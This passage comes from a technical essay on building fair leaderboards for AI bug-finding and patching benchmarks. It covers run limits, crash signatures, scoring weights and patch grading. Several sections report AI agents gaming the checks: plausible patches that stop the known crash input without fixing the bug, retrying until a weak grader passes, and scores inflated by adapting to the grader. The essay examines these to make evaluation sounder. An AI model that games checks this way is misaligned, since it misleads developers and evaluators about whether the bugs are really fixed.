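Sheng and colleagues have not reported how the leaderboard would change without the stored analysis. The closest evidence comes from *FuzzingBrain V2*, which removed parts of the newer system one at a time. Without the tools that show which code an input ran, V2 found 28 bugs instead of 36, and one of the 12 hard ones instead of nine. But every version kept the static analysis and used the same set of models, so the experiment can't show how much the call graph helps, or whether it helps some models more than others.

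This would be fairly easy to test in FuzzingBrain because its scripts already have to handle empty results. The service would answer queries as usual in one set of runs and return nothing for reachability and call paths in the other. It would still have to return function metadata, since the patching scripts need it to find and replace functions. For full scans, the model would also need something else to rank, such as a list of every function in the project.

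The effect on a comparison between models A and B is

(A with map − B with map) − (A without map − B without map)

Suppose model A proves 28 bugs with the map and 24 without it, while model B proves 26 and 14. The map helps B more and reduces A's lead from ten bugs to two. The leaderboard would show the models as nearly equal, although A is much better at navigating code without help.

Letting the models run SVF and CodeQL themselves within the same hour would reward those that can prepare their own analysis. Removing a few real calls from the graph would show which models detect that the data are incomplete, provided the scaffold lets them read the source. Each version would add at most 36 machine-hours per model, so an organiser could run all four on a few models without repeating them for every new release.

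## Limits on time, turns and money

After choosing the scaffold and inputs, an organiser still has to decide when to stop a run. A model that has found nothing after an hour might succeed in the next ten minutes or never, and letting it continue costs money. The choice of limit can change which model ranks first.

### Success by a given time

Let Tᵢ be the time a model needs to solve task i, with Tᵢ infinite if it never would. The share of N tasks solved by time t is

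F(t) = (number of tasks with Tᵢ ≤ t) / N

A leaderboard that stops every run at L minutes publishes one point on this curve, F(L). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots the same kind of curve against tokens instead of minutes. Each run counts as zero until the token at which it first succeeds and as one after that, and the curve is the average over all runs.

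Suppose model A solves 40% of the tasks within 10 minutes and 45% within an hour, while model B solves 20% and 60%. The middle row below holds if both solve rates rise steadily between those two times.

| Limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 42% | 36% |
| 60 minutes | 45% | 60% |

The curves cross after about 39 minutes, so A would rank first on a leaderboard with a 30-minute limit and B on one with a 60-minute limit. Both rankings are correct for their limits. A is the better choice for a developer who wants every commit checked within ten minutes, and B for someone who can leave an audit running for an hour.

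McFadyen and colleagues also measure how fast a curve is still rising when the budget runs out:

g = (F(cap) − F(cap / 2)) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in points gained per tenfold increase in the budget, and anything below one point counts as weak. At the one-hour limit, A's growth is about 10 points and B's is about 80, so a longer limit would probably raise both scores, and B's by much more.

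A single score also doesn't show why the unsuccessful runs ended. Suppose models C and D each solve 20 of 36 challenges, or 56%. C gave up on 4 of the others and hit the time limit on 12, while D gave up on 14 and hit the limit on 2. With more time, C could solve up to 32 challenges (89%), but D could solve only up to 22 (61%) unless the longer limit also made it give up less often. Statisticians call a run that hits the limit censored, because the time needed to solve the challenge is known only to exceed the limit. If the organiser records censored runs as failures, readers can't see this difference between C and D.

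### FuzzingBrain's hour

On the FuzzingBrain Leaderboard, a model has one hour in total for the PoV and the patch. Sheng and colleagues report that each patch attempt needs a full rebuild of the project, which often takes minutes. Suppose a model takes two minutes to write a patch and five to rebuild and test it, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success.

| PoV found after | Patch attempts left | Chance of a valid patch | Expected points |
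|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 92% | 7.5 |
| 40 minutes | 2 | 51% | 5.1 |
| 50 minutes | 1 | 30% | 3.8 |

The model is equally good at patching in every row. A model that is slow to find PoVs will therefore also look weak at patching, and patches are worth three times as many points. In the competition, the team eased this problem by running three to five processes for each patching strategy, so a single machine might test 20 to 30 patches at once. The leaderboard's single machine could do the same, but the builds would compete for its processors.

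The hard cutoff also gives nearly identical runs very different scores. A valid patch earns six points after 59 minutes and none after 61. AIxCC instead used a time multiplier that gradually reduced the value of a result until the deadline.

Most of the team's results in the practice rounds came within 30 minutes, but that doesn't establish that an hour is generous. The system had more models and machines, and it stopped each strategy after 30 minutes by default. If that default applied in the practice rounds, a strategy that needed 45 minutes could not have finished, and the team's record of successful results doesn't show how many strategies this affected.

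A model could use up its five tries per strategy before the hour is over, so the time limit may not be what ends most runs. In that case, allowing two hours would change little unless the organisers also allowed more tries.

### What each unit favours

A wall-clock limit is easy to understand, since users also wait in minutes, but it favours models that run on fast servers. In an hour, a model can write at most 180,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, or 540,000 at 150 tokens a second. Speed also varies with the provider's load, so the same model could score lower on a busy day. A time limit doesn't cap spending either, because a scaffold can run many attempts in parallel.

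A limit on turns avoids these problems. A turn is one response from the model plus the results of any commands in it, however long the commands take. A turn limit favours models that do more per turn, for example by writing a script that tests fifty inputs instead of testing them one at a time.

Turns also become more expensive as a run goes on, because the scaffold usually resends the whole conversation to the model. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the total input over n turns is proportional to n(n + 1) / 2, so raising the cap from 50 turns to 250 multiplies the input by about 25. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert the turn limits on SWE-bench Pro into tokens, and got about 473,000 tokens for 50 turns and 16 million for 250, a 34-fold increase.

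A token limit doesn't depend on server speed, and it favours concise models. However, models divide text into tokens differently, so the same file may use up more of one model's budget than another's. The effect of a limit also depends on whether it includes input. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 used 84 input tokens for every output token, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 143 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used 188. A cap on total tokens therefore mostly limits rereading, and a scaffold that summarises old text can work for much longer before reaching it.

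A spending limit is closest to what a buyer cares about, and it favours cheap models, which get more attempts for the same sum. But a provider can change its prices overnight, and the results then no longer correspond to the stated limit. The organiser also has to track spending while the agent works. The framework that CRSBench runs on, by Chin and colleagues, sends model requests through a proxy that enforces the budget.

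The choice of unit matters even among models with nearly equal scores. Vals AI reports the average use of each resource per task on CyberBench. The entries ranked fourth to eighth on 5 November 2026 scored within 1.1 points of each other:

| Model | Score | Cost | Tokens | Time (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.31% | $3.05 | 4.34 million | 10:47 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.25% | $0.13 | 6.39 million | 15:50 |
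| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.48% | $1.25 | 19.50 million | 32:39 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.36% | $0.05 | 5.29 million | 28:22 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.24% | $2.13 | 4.66 million | 30:44 |

A 20-minute limit would cut off an average run by Haiku 5.5, MiMo V2.6 Flash or Kimi K3, but not by the two GPT models. Under a limit of five million tokens, only the average runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 would fit, and under a $1 limit, only those of GPT-6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Flash. The average Haiku 5.5 run would exceed all three limits. Real runs vary around these averages, so each limit would affect some runs of every model, but an organiser could change how these models rank by choosing a different unit.

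### Separate limits for finding and fixing

In CRSBench, OpenSSF gives an agent eight hours to find a bug and two hours to fix it. Each trial comes with $30 of model use, 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory, and each task gets three trials. The time limits are separate in an end-to-end run, so an agent that finds a bug in the eighth hour still has two hours to fix it.

When a run has several limits, the first one it reaches ends it. In the bug-finding test, OpenSSF reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 spent an average of $17.07 per trial, more than half its allowance. Its time to trigger a bug was 33 minutes, a small part of the eight-hour limit, so money was probably the tighter limit for this agent. Conventional fuzzers spend nothing on models, so only the time limit can stop them. Their time to trigger a bug was 28 minutes, although they found far fewer bugs.

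Neither limit seems to have mattered much for patching. The three agents in the patching test took far less than two hours on average and spent between $0.89 and $1.43 per trial. An organiser trying to save money could lower the patching limits with little effect on the scores, but lowering the $30 limit for finding would be riskier.

Generous limits make a benchmark expensive to run. The full CRSBench evaluation cost $31,000, including $21,000 for model use, and took 245,330 CPU-hours, or about 21 months on one 16-core machine. A full run of the FuzzingBrain Leaderboard takes at most 36 machine-hours per model. The limits explain only part of this difference, because CRSBench also covers many more vulnerabilities and repeats every task.

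### Three models with the same 100 turns

FuzzingBrain-Bench stops a run after 100 turns or 1,800 seconds, whichever comes first. A run continues after the model crashes the program, because the goal is to find as many different crashes as possible. Sheng and colleagues measured the resources three models used on the 77 challenges. The last row of the table shows each model's total cost divided by the number of challenges it crashed.

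| | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median turns | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| Average time | 491 s | 1,040 s | 259 s |
| Average tokens | 1.9 million | 7.0 million | 3.8 million |
| Average cost per challenge | $2.51 | $3.29 | $0.56 |
| Challenges crashed | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| Cost per challenge crashed | $3.22 | $5.07 | $1.24 |

The limits were the same for all three models but restricted them very differently. Haiku typically used all its turns in little more than four minutes, so the 30-minute limit had almost no effect on it. With only the time limit, it could have taken nearly 700 turns at that pace, about seven times as many, and its score might have been closer to the others.

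Sonnet cost less per token than Opus but more per challenge, because it processed almost four times as many tokens. Haiku cost the least per challenge crashed, but 33 of its 35 successes were on challenges that all three models crashed, so its low cost is a poor guide to the cost of crashing the harder ones.

Opus usually ended its runs itself, treating the task as finished. On the 33 challenges that all three models crashed, Opus ran for an average of 260 seconds and found 73 distinct crashes, while Sonnet ran for 1,192 seconds and found 89. In each of the three challenges from ImageMagick, an image-processing program, Opus found one crash and Sonnet found two. On the 13 challenges that no model crashed, Opus ran for an average of 889 seconds. By stopping early, Opus therefore probably missed more crashes in programs it had already crashed than in programs it had not.

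The prompt is partly responsible. The model is told to find all the vulnerabilities and not to stop after the first, and the scaffold reminds it to keep looking after a crash. But the prompt also lets the model finish once it is "CERTAIN" that no more remain. Sonnet and Haiku rarely did so, and Sheng and colleagues conclude that these two models followed the instructions more closely. Opus may instead have followed the instructions but wrongly judged that it had found everything. That would be a different fault in the model, and a stricter prompt would hide it without improving the model's judgment of when a search is complete.

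Stopping early also has advantages. Opus crashed ten more challenges than Sonnet and cost $60 less over the whole benchmark. A user who pays for every token may prefer a model that doesn't spend another 50 turns looking for a second crash.

An organiser could test how much Opus could have found by removing its permission to end the run and asking it to continue whenever it tried to stop. McFadyen and colleagues used a similar method on five benchmarks outside security. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. A run ended when the model gave three equivalent answers in a row or used up its tokens, or, in half the runs, when it was told that its answer was correct. Average performance rose by 6 to 17 points after the first submission.

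For those gains, a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, so they matter most where a user can check the answers, as with PoVs.

### A changed time limit on Terminal-Bench

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its agent, OB-1, that seemed to put it first on Terminal-Bench. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, but the company had set 30 minutes for every task. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, left two unchanged and shortened three. The organisers believed the company had acted in good faith, but they replaced its score with a footnote until it could rerun the tasks.

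The next day, OB-1 regained first place under the correct limits. It had not needed the extra time to lead, but the organisers could not have known that from the original results. They added a check of the limits to their approval process.

The current version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, instead gives every task eight hours, which leading models rarely use up. The organisers first ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected the agents to need, then chose a setting that left the scores unchanged. A limit this long mainly stops runs that have got stuck, and speed has little effect on the ranking.

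Models can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still sometimes ran out of time. Terminal-Bench treats any change in the agents' resources as a new major version, which requires new runs. Under that rule, a score from a 30-minute limit would not be comparable with one from a five-minute limit.

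### How success grows with the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with Irregular, a security company, to measure how extra tokens affect success on security tasks, using models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its scaffold compacted older parts of the conversation so that long runs could continue. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

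Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. If the trend continued, a score of 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

McFadyen and colleagues evaluated ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text. The limit was 50 million tokens, far more than most evaluations allow, but the success rates of all ten models were still rising at that point. The scores were therefore lower bounds on what the models could do.

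A low cap can also hide differences between models, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this by task length, the time a skilled person would need. The leading models could complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate with 50 million.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. No model it tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A leaderboard with a cap of 10 million tokens would have recorded the same failure for every model.

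Caps matter less once the tasks are easy for the models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. Some scores also level off within the usual limits. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget on SWE-bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

AISI's tasks differ from finding a bug in source code and writing a PoV. The closest evidence for that kind of work is Shi and colleagues' experiment, in which removing the $10 cap raised Opus 4.6's score by nearly 25 points. This fits AISI's findings and suggests that testing with a tight budget can greatly underestimate what a model can do on vulnerability tasks too.

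A single long attempt is not especially expensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The expense comes from running many tasks several times. To find a sensible limit, Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an organiser makes 100 attempts under three different caps:

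| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 | $99 | $20 |
| $5 | 40 | $409 | $10 |
| $20 | 45 | $1,269 | $28 |

The $1 cap ends most attempts before they can succeed, while most of the extra money allowed by the $20 cap goes on attempts that fail anyway, so a buyer might choose $5. An organiser measuring the most a model can do would choose $20 or more, because the $5 cap misses five successes. The cheapest cap also differs between models, so a shared limit chosen to suit one could put the others at a disadvantage.

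### Processors and memory

A faster machine fits more work into a time limit, which leaves time for more patch attempts, as CRSBench's incremental builds do. Sheng and colleagues specify one virtual machine for the leaderboard but not its size, and the machines in the competition had between 32 and 192 cores. Two people who repeated the benchmark at opposite ends of that range would in effect be using different time limits. Slow builds would matter less under a cap on tokens or money, because the model uses neither while it waits.

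Hardware can also affect scores even when time isn't short. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources and found a gap of six percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources (p < 0.01). That gap is larger than the difference between many neighbouring entries at the top of leaderboards.

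*Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), ZenML's summary of the study, reports that giving a task up to three times its specified resources mainly prevented failures unrelated to the agent's work, such as a run ended by a brief spike in memory use. With more than that, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. Anthropic therefore recommends setting two figures for each task, a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher amount at which the system stops the run.

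The same problem could easily arise in security tasks, because sanitizers make programs slower and use more memory. A memory limit that is ample for an ordinary build may end a run during a sanitizer build. An organiser who records this as the model's failure would be measuring the machine's memory limit instead of the model's ability.

### Publishing the whole curve

Fuzzing researchers also have to choose how long a trial should last. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on Magma, a benchmark with 127 known bugs. The fuzzers reached the faulty code for 77 bugs but triggered only 43. Because the experiment used only one trial length, it can't show whether a day was long enough to rank the fuzzers. But Magma records when a fuzzer reaches and triggers each bug, so a single long trial can provide results for every shorter limit.

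Organisers can do the same with models by recording the time, turns, tokens and money used when each run first succeeds, which takes almost no extra work. FuzzingBrain-Bench already saves a log of every turn, all the inputs the model submitted and the reason each run ended, so anyone with those files could draw the curves for its three models.

The curve is exact only if the model behaves the same way under every limit. FuzzingBrain-Bench warns the model when its turns are running low and asks it to submit any inputs it hasn't tried. A model with a 50-turn limit would get that warning earlier, so its results might differ from the first 50 turns of a 100-turn run. Rerunning a few challenges with the shorter limit would show how much this matters.

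Extending the curve beyond the current limit costs money only for the tasks that remain unsolved. Suppose a model fully solves 20 of FuzzingBrain's 36 challenges within the hour. Continuing the other 16 for three more hours would take at most 48 machine-hours, plus the cost of the model. The organisers could extend the runs for only the leading models and stop once the curves level off.

Many evaluators don't publish the limits they used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, company reports and leaderboards for five benchmarks outside security. Of these, 69% didn't report a token limit, 77% didn't report a time limit, and 93% didn't report a limit on turns or on cost. Readers can't tell whether these evaluations had no limit or had one that wasn't reported.

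With the full curves, a developer who needs an answer in ten minutes and an auditor who can wait an hour could each find the ranking for their time limit. If the organiser also published separate counts of input and output tokens, readers could recalculate the costs when a provider changed its prices.

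## What counts as a success and how points are added

Suppose an agent sets out to find the caption bug and instead triggers a crash in `read_header` that nobody knew about. Some graders would count this as a success and others as a failure, so the same run could score differently on two leaderboards.

### Which crashes count

The simplest rule accepts any input that makes the sanitizer report an error. FuzzingBrain's scripts work this way, so the `read_header` crash would count.

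CyberGym's grader runs each input on two builds of the program, one from just before the maintainers fixed the recorded bug and one from just after. The input must crash the first build but not the second. The `read_header` crash happens in both, so that input fails the test. This test suits CyberGym's standard task, where the agent must reproduce one described bug, but it makes the result depend on the maintainers' fix. *PoCo* (2025) uses a similar test for attacks on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and describes two risks. If the fix is incomplete, a correct input may still work on the fixed code and fail the test. The fix may also block an input that never triggered the bug, and that input would pass. The second risk is smaller in CyberGym because the input must crash the program, but it remains if one commit fixes two bugs.

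The choice between these rules can change a ranking. In their end-to-end test, Shi and colleagues first counted all runs in which an agent found and fixed any bug, then only those in which the patch also stopped the recorded PoC.

| Agent and model | Fixed any bug | Also stopped the recorded PoC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.2% | 7.6% |

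The order reverses, although the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The effect is clearer for newer models. On the larger set of 920 tasks, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22.1 points (65.9% to 43.8%) under the first rule and by 1.7 (22.2% to 20.5%) under the second. Most of GPT-5.4's lead therefore came from runs that didn't stop the recorded PoC. Shi and colleagues treat these runs as valid successes, since a project usually contains more than one bug. In a few, the agent may instead have patched the recorded bug too narrowly, stopping its own PoC but not the original one.

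### Counting distinct crashes

FuzzingBrain-Bench also accepts any crash outside the fuzzing harness, but it gives more credit for finding several different ones. The grader must then decide when two crashes are different. Sheng and colleagues give each crash a signature, made up of the type of fault and up to three function names from the crash report. For the caption bug, the report might contain these function calls, with the most recent first:

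```
heap-buffer-overflow
  memcpy (sanitizer's version)    removed
  read_caption                    kept
  load_image                      kept
  LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput          removed
```

The grader removes functions that belong to the sanitizer, the fuzzing engine, system libraries or the harness. It strips parameter lists from the remaining names, drops repeated names and keeps the first three. The signature here is `heap-buffer-overflow|read_caption|load_image`. A second file with a 50-letter caption would produce the same signature and earn no more points.

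A long caption inside a metadata block reaches the same faulty line by another route and produces a new signature, `heap-buffer-overflow|read_caption|read_metadata|load_image`. The model gets credit for two crashes, although a single added line would fix both. Sheng and colleagues accept this because finding the underlying cause of every crash by hand would take too long.

Signatures can also merge separate bugs. In the AIxCC final, the network tool shadowsocks had five heap overflows that differed only by line number, all in one large function, `json_parse_ex`. FuzzingBrain-Bench's signatures leave out line numbers, so these five would count as one if the program reached them through the same functions. FuzzingBrain's competition system identified crashes by file and line, so it would treat them as separate bugs.

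Fuzzing researchers have the same difficulty. Hazimeh and colleagues avoid it in Magma by adding a small check beside each known bug to record when an input meets the conditions for the fault. For the caption bug, the check would test whether the length is above 16 just before the copy. This makes the count exact for known bugs, but someone has to analyse each one by hand, and a crash in `read_header` would score no points.

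### Why each input runs three times

Some inputs crash a program only some of the time, or in a different place each time. FuzzingBrain-Bench therefore runs each input three times and counts it only if all three runs crash with the same signature.

One model submitted the same 150,032-byte file to ImageMagick twice, on turns 66 and 87. The file made four functions call one another in a loop until the program ran out of stack memory. A signature keeps only three function names, so it depended on where in the loop the memory ran out. The first submission happened to give the same signature in all three runs and counted as a new crash, but the second gave two different signatures and would have earned nothing. So another model could find the same bug, submit it once and get no credit.

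Whether a bug counts can also depend on how many times the input is run. AIxCC's organisers ran each input 100 times by default. According to Zhang and colleagues, one bug in systemd, a program that manages Linux services, caused a crash only on the second execution, and competing systems that tried each input once threw away valid PoVs.

### FuzzingBrain-Bench's scores

FuzzingBrain-Bench has 77 challenges (36 in C, 32 in C++ and 9 in Java) from 43 open-source projects. Forty-five of the original bugs are memory errors, and the other 32 include failed assertions, uncaught exceptions and excessive memory use. The grader needs only the vulnerable build, so an incomplete fix by the maintainers cannot affect a score.

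A model's score is

score = Σ min(3, signatures) × difficulty weight

summed over all the challenges. The cap of three limits how much a model can gain from one bug with many signatures. Opus 4.8, for example, found 11 signatures in one challenge from FlatBuffers, a data-format library, but received credit for three. The weights come from the results of the three models that Sheng and colleagues tested.

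| Weight | Result that sets it | Challenges | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three models crashed it | 33 | 99 |
| 2 | two models crashed it, at least one with three or more signatures | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | any other result | 11 | 99 |
| 4 | one model crashed it, with one or two signatures | 11 | 132 |
| 5 | no model crashed it | 13 | 195 |

Opus 4.8 scored 196 of the 579 available points, Sonnet 4.6 scored 156 and Haiku 4.5 scored 58. Readers can use the models' results for each challenge to recalculate the totals without the cap or the weights.

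| Counting rule | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges crashed | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| All signatures | 142 | 138 | 61 |
| At most three signatures per challenge | 107 | 103 | 54 |
| At most three, with weights (published score) | 196 | 156 | 58 |

Opus and Sonnet found almost the same number of signatures, with or without the cap. The weights turn a 4% lead for Opus into a 26% lead in the published score, mainly because Opus was the only model to crash nine of the 11 challenges with a weight of 4. Finding a crash that other models miss may well deserve extra credit.

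Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are circular, since they come from the same results they are used to score. If Haiku had crashed the challenge from Hunspell, a spell checker, that challenge's weight would have fallen from 4 to 3, and Opus would have lost a point without doing anything differently. Each weight also depends on one run per model, so a single lucky crash can change it.

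The weights also make it hard to compare these models with later ones. Challenges that none of the three models crashed account for 195 points, so none of the three could earn those points. A new model could earn up to 15 points on each of those challenges, but at most 3 points on each challenge that all three models crashed. All three are Anthropic models, so a model from another company might score higher simply because it fails on different bugs.

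Sheng and colleagues plan to use more models, repeat the runs and adjust the weighting rules until the scores correlate well enough with an established leaderboard. More models and repeated runs should help, but if the rules are adjusted to match the leaderboard, the match is no longer independent evidence that the weights are right. Setting the weights with one group of models and ranking another would remove this circularity.

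### Patches that stop the crash but not the bug

The main risk in grading patches is accepting one that stops the known input from triggering the bug without fixing the cause. *PatchIsland* (2026) distinguishes correct patches from plausible ones, which it defines as those that compile, stop the crash and pass the project's tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls input-replay checks "complete but not sound", because a patch may pass them all and still leave the bug reachable another way.

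Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens on vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final. Two experts examined patches that had compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the functionality tests. They rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a simpler patching agent (46%). Some patches stopped an endless loop by setting a fixed iteration limit, without correcting the underlying fault. A patch for the image library libavif removed a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which the tests did not check for.

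In 2025, Meta found a larger gap with AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of bugs found by fuzzing. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced patches that compiled and stopped the crash for 61.1% of the bugs, but for only 5.3% did the patches also pass ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the maintainers' fix. The comparison ran both patched programs on the same inputs and checked whether their variables held the same values.

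Security experts also reviewed 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing, all written by another model, Llama 4 Maverick. They accepted only five. The comparison passed all five, along with seven that the experts rejected. It filtered out most of the bad patches, but more than half of those it passed were still wrong.

These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did worse under PatchBench's stricter checks. Shen and colleagues also warn that ordinary fuzzing is a weak test of a patched program, because the fuzzer tries to reach more code and may rarely return to the bug.

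### Stricter tests for patches

Suppose the only known PoV for the caption bug has a caption of length 40, and the project's tests never read a caption. The table shows how four patches would do under three checks.

| Patch | Stops the known PoV and passes the tests | Stops PoVs of other lengths | Matches the maintainers' fix on ordinary files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject captions of length 40 | yes | no | yes |
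| Delete all captions | yes | yes | no |
| Cut captions to 16 characters | yes | yes | yes |
| Reject captions over 16 characters | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last two patches pass all three checks.

AIxCC got its additional PoVs from the competing teams. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a bug itself before getting credit for a patch, which disadvantaged systems that were better at patching. The organisers dropped this rule for the final. How strict the test was still depended on what the teams happened to find. If only one team had proved a bug, only that team's PoVs were available.

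Sheng and colleagues require a patch to stop all known PoVs. Their leaderboard runs one model at a time, so there are no rival teams to supply PoVs, and they don't say whether the leaderboard adds any to those the model finds. If it doesn't, a model that finds one narrow PoV faces an easier patching test than a model that finds several.

CRSBench avoids this by preparing variant PoVs in advance and using them to test every agent's patches. In OpenSSF's patching trials, agents succeeded 89.6% of the time when the crash occurred in a function that the reference fix changed, compared with 80.8% when the crash site did not match the fix at all. Some agents may be patching the crash site instead of the cause, although the bugs in the second group may also be harder in other ways.

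Vals AI's CyberBench checks that a patch stops the original PoC, then compares the patched program with the maintainers' version on hidden inputs. In one task, the XML-parsing library libxml2 could use memory after releasing it. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed how the program looks up a namespace in `SAX2.c`, near the symptom, and failed on security. GPT-5.5 passed by changing `parserInternals.c` to correct how long the data stays in memory.

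A patch doesn't have to resemble the maintainers' to pass. In OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, three models passed with small changes to one file, while the maintainers had made a broader fix in two others. Comparing behaviour instead of code allows for this, but it can still reject a good patch. If the maintainers' patch rejects files with long captions and the agent's patch shortens the captions, both are safe, but they would give different results on a hidden file with a 20-letter caption. The hidden inputs must therefore be ones that every correct patch would handle the same way.

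A grader also needs a rule for runs that produce no clear result. If a patched program hangs before it reaches the bug, the sanitizer reports nothing, and a grader that relies only on sanitizer reports would accept the patch. *P2Patch* (2026) therefore records each PoV as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and treats failed builds and timeouts as inconclusive. AutoPatchBench is more lenient. If the comparison times out on both the agent's version and the maintainers', Meta assumes that the patch preserved the program's behaviour.

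### Two points for a PoV, six for a patch

Each PoV or patch that the grader accepts adds points to the total according to its weight. If model A has 20 accepted PoVs and 4 accepted patches, and model B has 10 and 8, the weights determine which model scores higher.

| Points per PoV and patch | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 64 | 68 |
| 1 and 1 | 24 | 18 |

B ranks first on the FuzzingBrain Leaderboard, but A would rank first if patches and PoVs had equal weights. The order changes when a patch is worth 2.5 times as much as a PoV. The leaderboard uses a ratio of 3, so a small reduction would reverse the ranking.

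FuzzingBrain justifies giving patches more weight by their complexity and practical impact. The complexity argument is doubtful, because most agents in OpenSSF's end-to-end test had more trouble finding bugs than fixing them. The FuzzingBrain Leaderboard makes finding bugs easier by supplying the right fuzzer, but the relative difficulty of the two tasks there still needs to be measured. Practical impact is a better argument, since a developer who receives a working patch has less left to do than one who receives only a crashing file.

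The two counts are also not independent, because a model usually needs a PoV before it can write and test a patch. If a model proves a bug with probability p and then repairs it with probability q, its expected score per challenge is

p × (2 + 6q)

With p at 50% and q at 80%, this is 3.4 points. Raising q by ten percentage points adds 0.3 points, while raising p by the same amount adds 0.68. Getting better at finding bugs can therefore raise the total more than getting better at fixing them, even though a patch is worth three times as much as a PoV.

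Patching doesn't depend entirely on having a PoV. FuzzingBrain's XPatch strategy needs none, and four models in the DEF CON test patched one more bug than they had proved. To measure patching separately, an organiser can give every model the same working PoVs, as CyberBench does. FuzzingBrain's site shows the number of PoVs and patches behind each total, so readers who prefer other weights can recalculate the ranking.

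### False reports

A false report is a PoV or patch that a system submits as valid but that is wrong. In the AIxCC final, only 23.3% of FuzzingBrain's patches were accurate. The competition's accuracy multiplier lowered the score for false reports. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, also describes penalties for submitting several patches for the same cause. The leaderboard counts only successes, so false reports do not lower a system's score there.

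Two models that each produce ten PoVs and eight valid patches would both score 68 points, even if one submitted ten patches in total and the other 40. A developer would have to reject two bad patches from the first model and 32 from the second. The security company depthfirst argues that benchmarks should report the number of false positives per confirmed bug.

To do this for patches, an organiser needs to record which patches the agent submitted as finished, since failed attempts that it discards don't waste a developer's time. The final check must also be stricter than the tests the agent can run. If the two are the same, the agent can keep trying until a patch passes, and the record will show no false reports even if many of the patches are wrong.

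### Faulty tasks and high scores

Faulty tasks also cause grading errors, which matter most at the top of a ranking. On CyberGym, depthfirst found failures that it attributed to the benchmark instead of the agent. In some tasks, the description, the fix and the recorded answer did not agree. In others, the agent's input triggered a different bug, or the sanitizer's report did not match the expected one. depthfirst concludes that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may not reflect a meaningful difference in ability. It doesn't say how many tasks are faulty, and it sells security tools, so it has an interest in how people judge these scores.

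Five percentage points on CyberGym are about 75 tasks. TrendAI's score of about 97% means at most about 45 of the 1,507 tasks are impossible to pass, so impossible tasks can't account for all the failures of a system that scores 90%. But a task can be faulty and still be possible to pass. If the description points to one bug and the fix repairs another, an agent that follows the description will fail, while one that tries many different crashes may succeed. A high score can then partly reflect how well a system has adapted to the grader.

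Careful screening removes many of these tasks. When Shi and colleagues prepared their benchmark, experts rejected 26% of the tasks that had passed every earlier step, often because the tests did not cover the vulnerable code well enough. Vals AI limits CyberBench's patching test to the 56 tasks it can grade reliably. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, each challenge comes with a private reference input that produced the same crash in three runs, so a crash is known to be possible even in the 13 challenges where no model caused one. Without such a check, organisers can have an expert try to solve tasks by hand, starting with those that every strong system fails.

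## Keeping known answers away from the agent

An organiser needs a working PoV to confirm that a task is solvable, and often needs a known fix to grade patches. An agent that obtains either can score points without finding or repairing anything. The fix for the caption bug is a single line, so a model that has memorised it, or comes across it during the run, only has to copy it.

### Three routes to the answer

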